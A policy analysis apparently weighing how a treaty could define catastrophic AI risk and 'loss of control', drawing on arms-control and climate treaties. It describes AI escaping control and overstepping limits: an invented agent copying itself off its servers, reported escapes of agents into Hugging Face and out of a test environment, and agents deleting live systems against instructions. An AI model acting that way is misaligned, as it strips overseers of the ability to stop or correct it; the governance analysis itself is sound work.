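New chemicals are a bigger problem for the schedules than for the ban. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts from science and industry warned that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical weapons may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. People could use AI to search for these chemicals. They could also use synthesis-planning software to find a way to make a known agent from unscheduled ingredients, which they could buy without alerting anybody. The group wants the OPCW to run the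 same searches first to find these "blind spots" in its inspections.

None of these chemicals would be legal as a weapon. The SIPRI brief says that the general-purpose criterion will extend the ban to new chemicals as they appear, although these chemicals could make it harder to verify compliance and to identify who carried out an attack. The convention prohibits developing chemical weapons as well as making them, so a state that used AI to design one for war would breach it before producing any.

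An AI treaty would have to cover AI models, which the convention doesn't. A model isn't a toxic chemical, and a drug-design tool such as MegaSyn isn't equipment "specifically designed" for use with chemical munitions. The OPCW working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and suggests that it contribute to certification standards instead.

### The biological treaty has no inspectors

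The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar criterion. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site quotes it as banning biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protection and the prevention of disease. It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The first ban requires the holder to have a justification for the agent and doesn't mention intent, which makes the test slightly more objective.

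The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules, no inspectors and no routine declarations like those the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the violation of the biological convention notorious.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty failed because other governments couldn't inspect the programme. The treaty's wording wasn't at fault, since nobody could have justified what the programme made as serving a peaceful purpose.

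Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. The chemical convention lets a Party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) records that it failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its rights as a member. Still, because the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, nobody could claim that chlorine's absence from the schedules made it a legal weapon, and the argument over Syria was about who had dropped it.

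### What writers on AI have borrowed

AI treaty proposals that cite the Chemical Weapons Convention have mostly borrowed its institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from its schedules and inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a model for regulating materials and factories with both peaceful and harmful uses, and says it works even where production is easy to conceal. Syria's record suggests that this last claim is too strong.

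*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) comes closer to a purpose test, although it builds on the laws of war rather than the general-purpose criterion. It defines AI weaponization as either the "intentional employment" of an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or the "objective immediate capability" to do either. The intent criterion distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist. Gupta and Reddie add the capability criterion because intent is hard to prove and a test based on intent alone would apply too late to prevent harm.

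This definition is too broad for a treaty on catastrophe. An asymmetric advantage could come from better military logistics. The definition also counts a model that can find unknown software flaws as weaponized, whatever the developer's purpose, even if a security firm built it to fix those flaws.

### An AI version

The hypothetical clauses below show what a treaty modeled more closely on the Chemical Weapons Convention might look like. In them, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

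1. No Party may develop, keep or run an AI system that can cause a catastrophe or substantially help someone to cause one, unless it intends the system for a permitted purpose, and the system's abilities and scale of operation are consistent with that purpose.
2. The permitted purposes are industry, research, medicine, education and other peaceful activities; protection against dangerous AI; and military activities that do not depend on an AI system's ability to cause a catastrophe.
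3. Parties must declare, and open to inspection, every general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, every biological model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. This list does not limit clause 1.

Clause 1 starts with a capability threshold, which testers would struggle to apply, whereas anyone can look up whether chlorine is toxic. This difficulty matters less because of the exemption for permitted purposes, which covers a hospital or a software company whether or not its model is dangerous. The Parties would have to determine what a model can do only if its owner had no permitted purpose.

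A purpose-based clause may add little to existing law, because a government that uses AI to develop nerve gas or weaponise a virus is already breaking the chemical or biological weapons convention. The clause would mainly add coverage of cyberattacks and of whatever else AI makes possible that no treaty yet forbids.

The military exemption in clause 2 is the hardest part to negotiate. An army that uses a toxic rocket fuel doesn't need it to be toxic, but an army that buys an AI agent for breaking into networks wants the same skill that could bring down a country's hospitals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that nobody can restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the technology is identical and only its deployment differs. Identical technology doesn't rule out a purpose test, since the chlorine in a barrel bomb is also identical to the chlorine in a waterworks.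 But preparations for chemical warfare are visible. As the SIPRI brief notes, an army that wants to fight with chemicals has to fill special munitions, store them and train troops, and inspectors can look for all of that. Someone who turns a commercial model to cyberattacks may need only new instructions.

Clause 3 works best. Of the invented cases, it would require a developer to declare A, the large harmless model, and B, the small biology model. C, the distilled model, used 5×10^23 FLOP and is not on the list, but clause 1 would still forbid a Party to use it for an attack. If the numbers in clause 3 became obsolete, inspectors would miss some models they should see, but the ban in clause 1 would not change.

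### Quantities of something anyone can copy

A state that has one copy of a model can make a thousand within hours. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. An inspector could not infer the owner's purpose from the number of copies.

Microbes pose a milder version of this problem, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. The Biological Weapons Convention still refers to quantities, but a small amount of a microbe is much weaker evidence of a peaceful purpose than a small amount of sarin.

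The best substitute is probably the computing capacity that runs the model. Chips are physical and countable, and they limit how many copies can work at once. A university that says it is studying a model's behaviour might need a few servers, so running the model day and night on 10,000 chips would cast doubt on that stated purpose. The test fails for a large AI company, which can justify almost any number of chips by pointing to its customers. It also fails for uses that need little computation, such as designing one pathogen.

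"Types" may be more useful. An inspector could ask why a developer had trained a model on particular data, removed its safeguards or connected it to laboratory robots. A firm that claims to sell a customer service assistant couldn't easily explain a training set full of data on nerve agents. Gupta and Reddie helpfully suggest counting a dangerous ability only if the system already has it or could gain it with few resources. They would leave out a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets.

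Even so, permitted and forbidden work may require the same ability. MegaSyn had to predict toxicity to avoid it. The SIPRI brief gives the example of a user who asks an AI system how to spray a field with as little pesticide as possible. The user may be a farmer, or a terrorist who wants to spread a chemical agent, and it's unclear how the system could distinguish between them.

Records of how a model is used might help over a longer period. The OPCW working group suggests that national authorities watch for signs such as unusual query patterns, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new chemical ingredients without a legitimate context. These signs could justify a closer look at a company's customers. They would be less useful against a government that runs the model on its own computers and controls the logs.

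So the criterion suits specialised models better than general ones. A model trained purely to make viruses more lethal would resemble sarin, in that hardly anyone could justify having it. A general-purpose model is more like chlorine, except that its owner can plausibly claim every permitted purpose at once.

### Accidents have no hostile purpose

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The leak was a matter for safety law, and it wouldn't have violated the Chemical Weapons Convention even if the convention had been in force. The company kept the chemical for a permitted purpose, making pesticide, and in amounts consistent with that purpose.

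A treaty on AI catastrophe has to cover accidents itself rather than leave them to other law, because loss of control is one of the main things its supporters fear. The developer of D, the agent that copied itself off its servers, presumably meant to sell it as a product. Clause 1 would exempt D because of that purpose, and would also exempt a far more dangerous successor until the successor escaped.

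The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. If the test were whether a system has a justification, the Parties could agree that nothing justifies running a dangerous system without adequate means of shutting it down. The rule would then cover careless developers as well as hostile ones. But whether a system was prohibited would depend entirely on the requirement for adequate control, which would make the list of purposes redundant.

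### Presuming the worst

Scher and colleagues faced the same difficulty in the MIRI draft. Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence or "seek to" develop it, which depends on intent. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol on blinding lasers doesn't stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident, and say that their agreement has to prevent the accidental development of superintelligence. Article I therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, whatever their aim.

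Article II requires the Parties to presume that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A developer who wanted only a better translation program would be in the same legal position as one who wanted to build superintelligence.

Exceeding the limit already breaches Article IV. The presumption turns this breach of a technical limit into a breach of the treaty's primary purpose. That would matter when other Parties decided how to respond, since the draft provides for "Protective Actions" and contemplates disrupting a superintelligence project if necessary.

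There is a fair case for this, because any state that breaks the limit will offer an innocent explanation, and outsiders will seldom be able to disprove it. A developer with a safe project could also have asked the technical body for an exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention is equally strict about Schedule 1 chemicals. A state with two tonnes of sarin is in breach even if it says it wanted all of it for medical research.

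The inference is much weaker for AI, though. Sarin has almost no use except as a weapon, whereas the models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 together had millions of ordinary users. Developers also can't always get authorisation, because the United States and China can each veto exemptions. A Chinese hospital model might go unapproved because of a dispute over tariffs.

The wording also leaves unclear which limits count. Article IV requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but it also contains the bans, including one on further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. If C's developer forgot to report its run of 5×10^23 FLOP, the developer would, on one reading, count as trying to build superintelligence, even though inspectors might well have approved the run.

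The clause offers no way to rebut the presumption, and adding one would remove much of the danger. The treaty could give an accused state, for example, seven days to stop the run and give inspectors the code, the data and the partly trained model. If the inspectors found a translation program or an arithmetic mistake, the state would be held responsible only for exceeding the limit. If the state refused to stop, the other Parties would have better evidence of its aims than the FLOP count.

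## Agreeing on principles and leaving the definition for later

All of these definitions require states to accept a phrase or a number before they sign. States could instead sign a treaty that commits them to preventing AI catastrophes, sets up regular meetings, and leaves the definition of a catastrophe to later agreements.

Governments would probably reach agreement sooner if they settled the principles first and left the definition for later. Countries negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, and more than 150 of them signed it in June 1992, partly because it set no binding limits on emissions. Agreeing on whether a training ban should start at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP could take longer than 15 months.

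Early definitions also become outdated. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules. They could do so because the act was still a bill, not a treaty in force.

Leaving the definition for later could also give governments time to build trust. A government that doesn't know how its rivals will use a definition has reason to insist on the narrowest one available. After a few years of exchanging reports and sending experts to the same meetings, it might accept wording it would have refused at the start.

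### A framework convention for AI

Lawyers call this kind of treaty a framework convention. The states first accept general duties, then make them specific in further treaties called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines how one might work for AI. It would need a statement of objectives, broad commitments, and permanent bodies, such as a conference of the parties, to organise the later negotiations. The commitments would bind states from the start, even while the wording was vague.

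Their main argument is political. If current trends continue, they expect two rival treaties: one among the United States and its allies that places few restrictions on their own companies, and another among countries that feel left out, perhaps led by China, with strong duties to share AI's benefits. A convention with vague duties could bring both groups into one system. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control. Because large treaties are so hard to amend, a detailed one written too early might lock in poor rules for decades.

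However, Villalobos and Maas worry that some governments would treat the vague minimum as all they had to do, and that others would ratify the convention but refuse to join the protocols. They also doubt that it is safe to start with broad duties, because AI's dangers may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair. They cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that if states need a framework convention, they are probably already deadlocked, and the protocols will be slow too. The convention might even give the false impression that the world had regulated AI, and take the place of something better.

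They therefore recommend a hybrid, with detailed obligations where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. Compliance checks would begin immediately. The convention would list protocols that the Parties had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and Parties that complied would gain access to markets or to the benefits of AI.

This is a sensible design, but it depends on finding things states already agree on. One example in the proposal is a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods or might be misaligned, but those terms need defining as much as "catastrophe" does. A wide scope may also be the biggest advantage of a framework convention, according to the proposal. A treaty confined to catastrophe would lose some of that scope, including the promises to share benefits that might persuade poorer countries to join.

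### Dangerous interference with the climate

The 1992 climate convention aims to keep greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". Its drafters didn't specify that level, adding only that the world should reach it soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, without threatening food production, and in a way that lets economies develop.

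Scientists could not set a limit on warming by themselves. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said that deciding what is dangerous is a value judgement. Warming that a Canadian farmer could live with might make much of Tuvalu uninhabitable. The European Union settled on a limit of 2°C in 1996, and a UN conference adopted it in 2010. In 2015, 23 years after the convention, the Paris Agreement set a goal of "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. By then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 50% higher than in 1992.

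Countries still made progress in the intervening years. Industrialised countries began reporting their emissions by common methods, which they could do without knowing what was dangerous. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 even gave those countries numerical limits without saying what level of warming the limits were meant to avoid. But the United States, which had ratified the convention, never ratified Kyoto, and this is the kind of refusal that Villalobos and Maas warn about.

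Even the Paris goal is incomplete. The agreement doesn't specify which years are "pre-industrial", or how long the world must stay above 1.5°C to miss the goal. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C, but scientists usually judge warming by averages over about 20 years. The goal also applies to the world as a whole, so no single country can breach it.

Other framework conventions have been slow too. By Villalobos and Maas' count, two protocols to the biodiversity convention came into force 10 and 21 years after the convention did. Ozone was an exception, as governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention. The ozone negotiators had some luck, since only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and those companies could develop substitutes. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, too,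 but it isn't obvious what they would sell instead.

If states signed an AI convention in 2027, they would agree on what it was meant to prevent by 2030 if they moved as fast as the ozone talks did, but not until 2050 if they moved at the pace of the climate talks.

### A ban on nuclear explosions, whatever those are

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but deliberately doesn't define a nuclear explosion. American negotiators thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A list of permitted experiments, for example, would have led to an argument about every item.

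For most purposes the treaty doesn't need to define "nuclear explosion", because everyone agrees that a ten-kiloton blast is one. The dispute is about experiments that release millions of times less energy.

In these experiments, a weapons laboratory uses chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium. If the plutonium stays subcritical, each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, and the reaction dies out. If it becomes supercritical, the reaction grows, though the laboratory can design the experiment to stop the reaction after it releases as much energy as a few pounds of TNT. Early in the negotiations, the United States wanted to allow tests of up to four pounds, and France wanted a much higher limit. In 1995 the United States changed its position to "zero yield", which rules out supercritical experiments but allows subcritical ones.

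American governments have maintained that the other nuclear powers in the talks accepted the same standard, but it isn't in the treaty. American opponents of ratification have long argued that Russia and China might interpret the ban more loosely. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In February 2026 an American under secretary of state accused China of a secret test on June 22, 2020. Russia and China deny the accusations.

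The treaty's monitoring organisation recorded two very small seismic events on that day in 2020, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify their cause. Its network is meant to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is over 200,000 times the four pounds that the United States once wanted to allow. Inspectors could visit a suspected site only if the treaty were in force, and it isn't. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The dispute remains unresolved. In October 2025 President Trump cited other countries' testing when he announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis", although his energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

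A definition wouldn't settle the whole dispute, which is mostly about facts, since Russia and China deny having tested at all rather than claiming that small tests are legal. But without agreed wording, an accuser can always suspect that the other side is sincerely following a different rule, and a simple denial doesn't remove that suspicion.

"Nuclear explosion" has a clear meaning in nearly every case. "Catastrophic AI risk" is vaguer, like "dangerous interference", because there has been no AI catastrophe that everyone could point to as an example.

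### The wording of autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is two pages long, including a page of signatures. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. They should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino mentions no threshold for a frontier model and no test of what a company intended. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, so it matters little how frontier models or intent are defined.

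The title is the more serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the official American term now covers even spam filters. In the MIRI draft, "superintelligence" refers only to AI capable of destroying humanity. A treaty that banned superintelligence without defining it would forbid either almost the whole AI industry or only something that nobody is known to have built, depending on which meaning was used.

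The United States and China published separate written accounts of their September summit, and these differ even on what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The fact sheet also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to "AI" throughout. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson told reporters who asked about this that China respected the American choice, which is not a promise to use the term.

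The two governments presumably mean the same technology, so the difference may be harmless. The word "incidents" is more likely to cause trouble. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agent spent a week on Chinese servers, Beijing might expect a call on the first day, while Washington might wait to see whether the agent did any damage.

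Xi's preferred phrase is "always under human control", which ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes from his opening remarks in September. He repeated the idea in Shenzhen on November 19. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't explain who should have control or what they must be able to do. It also doesn't report any remarks by Trump about AI. Hours before the September talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. Both leaders could be sincere, since the phrase doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

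The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific promise to CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no mention of this promise in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean very little. Some warships have guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically once a sailor has switched them on, and switching them on would count as involvement.

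Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on November 30 that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate which systems need oversight or how serious an incident must be to count, and "beneficial use" could mean almost anything. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreeing on principles first may therefore delay domestic law as well as the definition.

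### What vagueness costs, and a way to limit it

Suppose "always under human control" had been a binding rule when the invented agent D copied itself off its developer's servers. A rival government would say that people lost control of D for a week. The developer's government would reply that people had control because they were able to shut D down. Inspectors couldn't settle this, because the governments would agree on the facts and disagree about what "control" means. The phrase might also support opposite policies. One government could read it as requiring a state office that can switch off any model, and another could read it as forbidding anyone to hold that much power.

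Waiting can also make the definition harder to agree on, just as it has probably made a ban on autonomous weapons harder to agree on. In five years, each government will know much better which definition of catastrophic AI risk would hurt its own companies and armed forces.

A vague statement of purpose does less harm if the treaty also imposes exact duties, such as reporting large training runs and escaped agents. The climate convention began with a vague aim and regular reports on emissions. But anyone can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and compare the trend with what governments report. AI has no equivalent independent check, so inspectors would need to verify the reports.

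The treaty could also discourage delay by setting a deadline. It might give the Parties two years to agree on a definition, after which a provisional one, such as all models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would apply automatically. A state that preferred vagueness would then gain little by stalling. Governments would bargain hard over the provisional number, which would use up some of the time that leaving out a definition was meant to save. But they might accept a number more readily if they expected to replace it later.

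## Whether loss of human control can be defined in law

A treaty that requires states to prevent or report a loss of control has to define that phrase, which has no settled meaning.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of loss of control in other industries. Car regulators can use the term for a skid, and nuclear regulators for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a mislaid radioactive source. Writers on AI also disagree about what it means. Some think only a machine more intelligent than people could escape control, while others think a "sufficiently capable" one could. Only some use the term to mean that people may never get control back.

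### The official wordings

The best-known definitions come from texts with different purposes. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote for some 30 governments, only describes risks. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, and those who sign it must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. California's SB 53 mentions control in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its list of incidents that developers must report. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

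China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published three versions of a safety framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. The 2024 version did not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), also describes more ordinary behaviour, such as refusing a user's instructions.

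| Text | Wording | Whose control? | Must the loss be lasting? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025 edition) | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | anyone's | yes, or at least hard to reverse | no |
| EU Code of Practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | humans' | no | no |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | the developer's or user's | no | yes, a foreseeable disaster |
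| SB 53, reportable incident | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | not specified | no | yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | seven alternatives | mostly designers' or operators' | no | only in the seventh |
| Chinese framework, 2025 | AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power (paraphrase) | humanity's | not specified | no |
| Chinese framework, 2026 | a model breaks rules or takes resources without authorisation (paraphrase) | not specified | no | no |

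Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a loss of control is any scenario in which an AI system does one of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- "deviates from rules" that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend
- subverts oversight or a shutdown mechanism
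- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

A treaty in English and Chinese would have a further problem because the usual Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is used for several different things. TC260 uses it both for a single robot that malfunctions in a group and for agents that misbehave. A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, quotes the 2025 framework using it for weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands, which English speakers would call proliferation. The glossary itself proposes that an AI system is out of control when it can't run as people intended, which would cover almost any software bug, or when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

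### Too early or too late

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same fault, because its definition of loss of control includes deviating from a rule. A shop's chatbot would meet that definition if it offered a refund after being told never to do so. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and broke an instruction in one of every 10,000, the company would have 100 losses of control a day.

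More serious malfunctions would count too. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both failures should be fixed, but neither system escaped human control. A definition this broad does little harm in a bill that only orders an evaluation, but in a treaty with sanctions it would put every state with an AI industry permanently in breach.

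The EU Code has a similar problem if read literally, because people can't "reliably direct" a model that ignores an instruction. Stix and colleagues argue against this reading because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a "significant impact on the Union market". Their argument is probably right under EU law, but treaty drafters can't count on a court to accept it, so they would do better to write the limit into the definition.

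The International AI Safety Report's wording requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. This excludes malfunctions but makes loss of control hard to prove in time. Suppose that an agent has been out of control for three days, and another government asks whether a clear path exists. The developer will say that it has a plan, and if that plan fails, it can propose another. Nobody can prove that no path exists until people have tried everything reasonable, and by then a duty to notify is of little use.

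It is also unclear how difficult regaining control must be for the report's definition to apply. Stix and colleagues discuss a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues think this scenario meets the definition, but a government accused of causing it could reply that people did regain control.

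### The escaped agent under each wording

Case D is the invented agent that copied itself off its developer's servers, ran for a week and hurt nobody. Leaving aside the limits some of these texts place on which models they cover, the answers are:

- International AI Safety Report: probably not a loss of control, because the developer did shut D down.
- EU Code: yes on the literal reading, but probably no on the narrower one.
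- SB 53: D evaded its developer's control, but the clause on loss of control incidents doesn't apply without a death or injury.
- Hawley-Blumenthal bill: yes, several times over.
- Chinese framework of 2025: D copied itself and used outside resources, but no inspector could show that it was self-aware or wanted power.
- Chinese framework of 2026: yes, as "behaviour deviating from expectations".

Real incidents raise the same doubt. In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) stated that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. In August, according to The Straits Times, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Both incidents would be losses of control under the bill. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, probably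 neither would be, and the June statement would still be true.

### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues propose dividing loss of control into three degrees, based on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

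To see which degree people usually mean, Stix and colleagues went through 130 publications. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 with outcomes concrete enough to put a price on. They converted each cost in dollars to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10^14).

The scale ends at 100, which represents a cost of $550 trillion. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation.

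Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, including two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The other four ended in human extinction. None of the 12 was a deviation, because even the least expensive cost about $30 billion (a score of 71). Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover the minor AI failures that already happen.

That describes how researchers use the phrase, but it is weak evidence of where a law should set the threshold. People who write about AI disasters tend to choose large ones, and requiring a price excluded 28 of the 40 scenarios.

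Stix and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario lies on the diagonal as a result, and the graph in effect has one dimension. Half of the estimates are their own rough calculations. Extinction may be overrepresented because it is easy to price. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is too uncertain, and they say that none of their boundaries is exact.

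For a treaty, the larger drawback is that a dollar threshold makes loss of control a harm trigger again. D would count as a deviation, however capable it was, because it did little damage. If the same agent had ended up in a power grid's control system, it might have counted as a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and those are the events other governments would most want to hear about. The degrees would be more useful for deciding what happens after a report, such as whether the Parties hold an emergency meeting.

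### Control over what?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of the literature on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, people must be able to choose and change their goals. They also need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must have compatible goals.

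By this definition, people have control if they can still get what they want, which may have little to do with whether they can command a machine. A city could lose control of its food supply because its delivery-scheduling software fails, even if the software had followed every instruction and never taken control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

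Their account explains the fear that society will come to depend on AI it can't manage, but it is too broad to use as a scope clause. A strike or a storm can also stop a city from getting food, and a treaty that covered every AI failure with such effects would cover much of the economy.

A clause on loss of control has to name the controller because, as Chin and colleagues point out, control is relative to who has it and at what level. When the agent D escaped, its developer lost control of it, and the owner of the outside servers lost control of a few machines, but neither of their governments lost control of anything important. Whether "humans lost control" is true therefore depends on which of these parties the speaker means.

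### A clause in six parts

An operative clause has to settle the system, the controller, the control function lost, the duration, the cause and the consequence. For a duty to notify other Parties, a hypothetical version might read:

> A loss of control occurs when an AI agent runs on a computer that neither its developer nor its operator has approved, or keeps running for more than 15 minutes after either of them orders it to stop, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone suffers harm.

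The system is any AI agent, because a compute threshold might leave D out.

In this definition, the controller is the developer or operator. The stricter-sounding phrase "anyone's control" would require an accuser to prove that nobody was directing the agent. A government that found such an agent on its servers would probably suspect a foreign intelligence service and couldn't easily rule that out. The drawback of naming the developer and operator is that the clause also covers a model that thieves have stolen and fully control. That is acceptable in a duty to notify, because other governments would want to know about the theft, but it would be wrong in a clause that punished a state for letting AI escape.

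*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses safety engineering to divide a control system into four parts: a controller that decides, an actuator that carries out the decision, the process under control, and a sensor that reports what is happening. Control can fail at any of these points. D's developer may have had a working off switch but not known that there was a copy to switch off. The clause therefore tests where the agent is running as well as whether it stops, and both usually leave records. It omits the word "direct", which appears in the EU Code, because an inspector would struggle to distinguish a failure to direct a model from a bad answer.

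The 15 minutes allow for an ordinary slow shutdown. The cause doesn't matter, because an inquiry into whether a model had deceived anyone could outlast the emergency. The EU Code likewise doesn't require deception or power-seeking, though it lists both among the possible sources of the risk.

The clause also does not require harm. Barrett and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether losing control of an AI is a harm in itself or only a dangerous state that may lead to harm. States could accept a duty to notify without taking a side, just as they report a radiation leak before anyone is ill.

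This wording would cover D as soon as it started running on an outside computer, and probably the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would exclude the wiped database and an incident that Bollinger and colleagues describe at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. An agent with a routine bug to fix decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The wording would exclude this incident, despite the great damage, because the agent had permission to work on that system.

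The clause misses slow losses of control. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators check the results less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of loss passive. The agent stays on approved computers, and nobody tells it to stop, so nobody finds out whether it would.

### A duty to keep a working off switch

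A treaty could instead define the control that people have to maintain. Guidelines on AI agents that China's cyberspace regulator issued with other bodies in May 2026 partly do this. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Get better" is too vague for an inspector to check, but a treaty could set a specific standard, such as requiring operators of covered systems to show every three months that they can stop every copy they run within 15 minutes.

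Shipping has a comparable rule that doesn't depend on agreement about when a ship counts as lost. The main convention on safety at sea requires crews to practise abandoning ship every month, and officials in a foreign port can ask to watch a drill.

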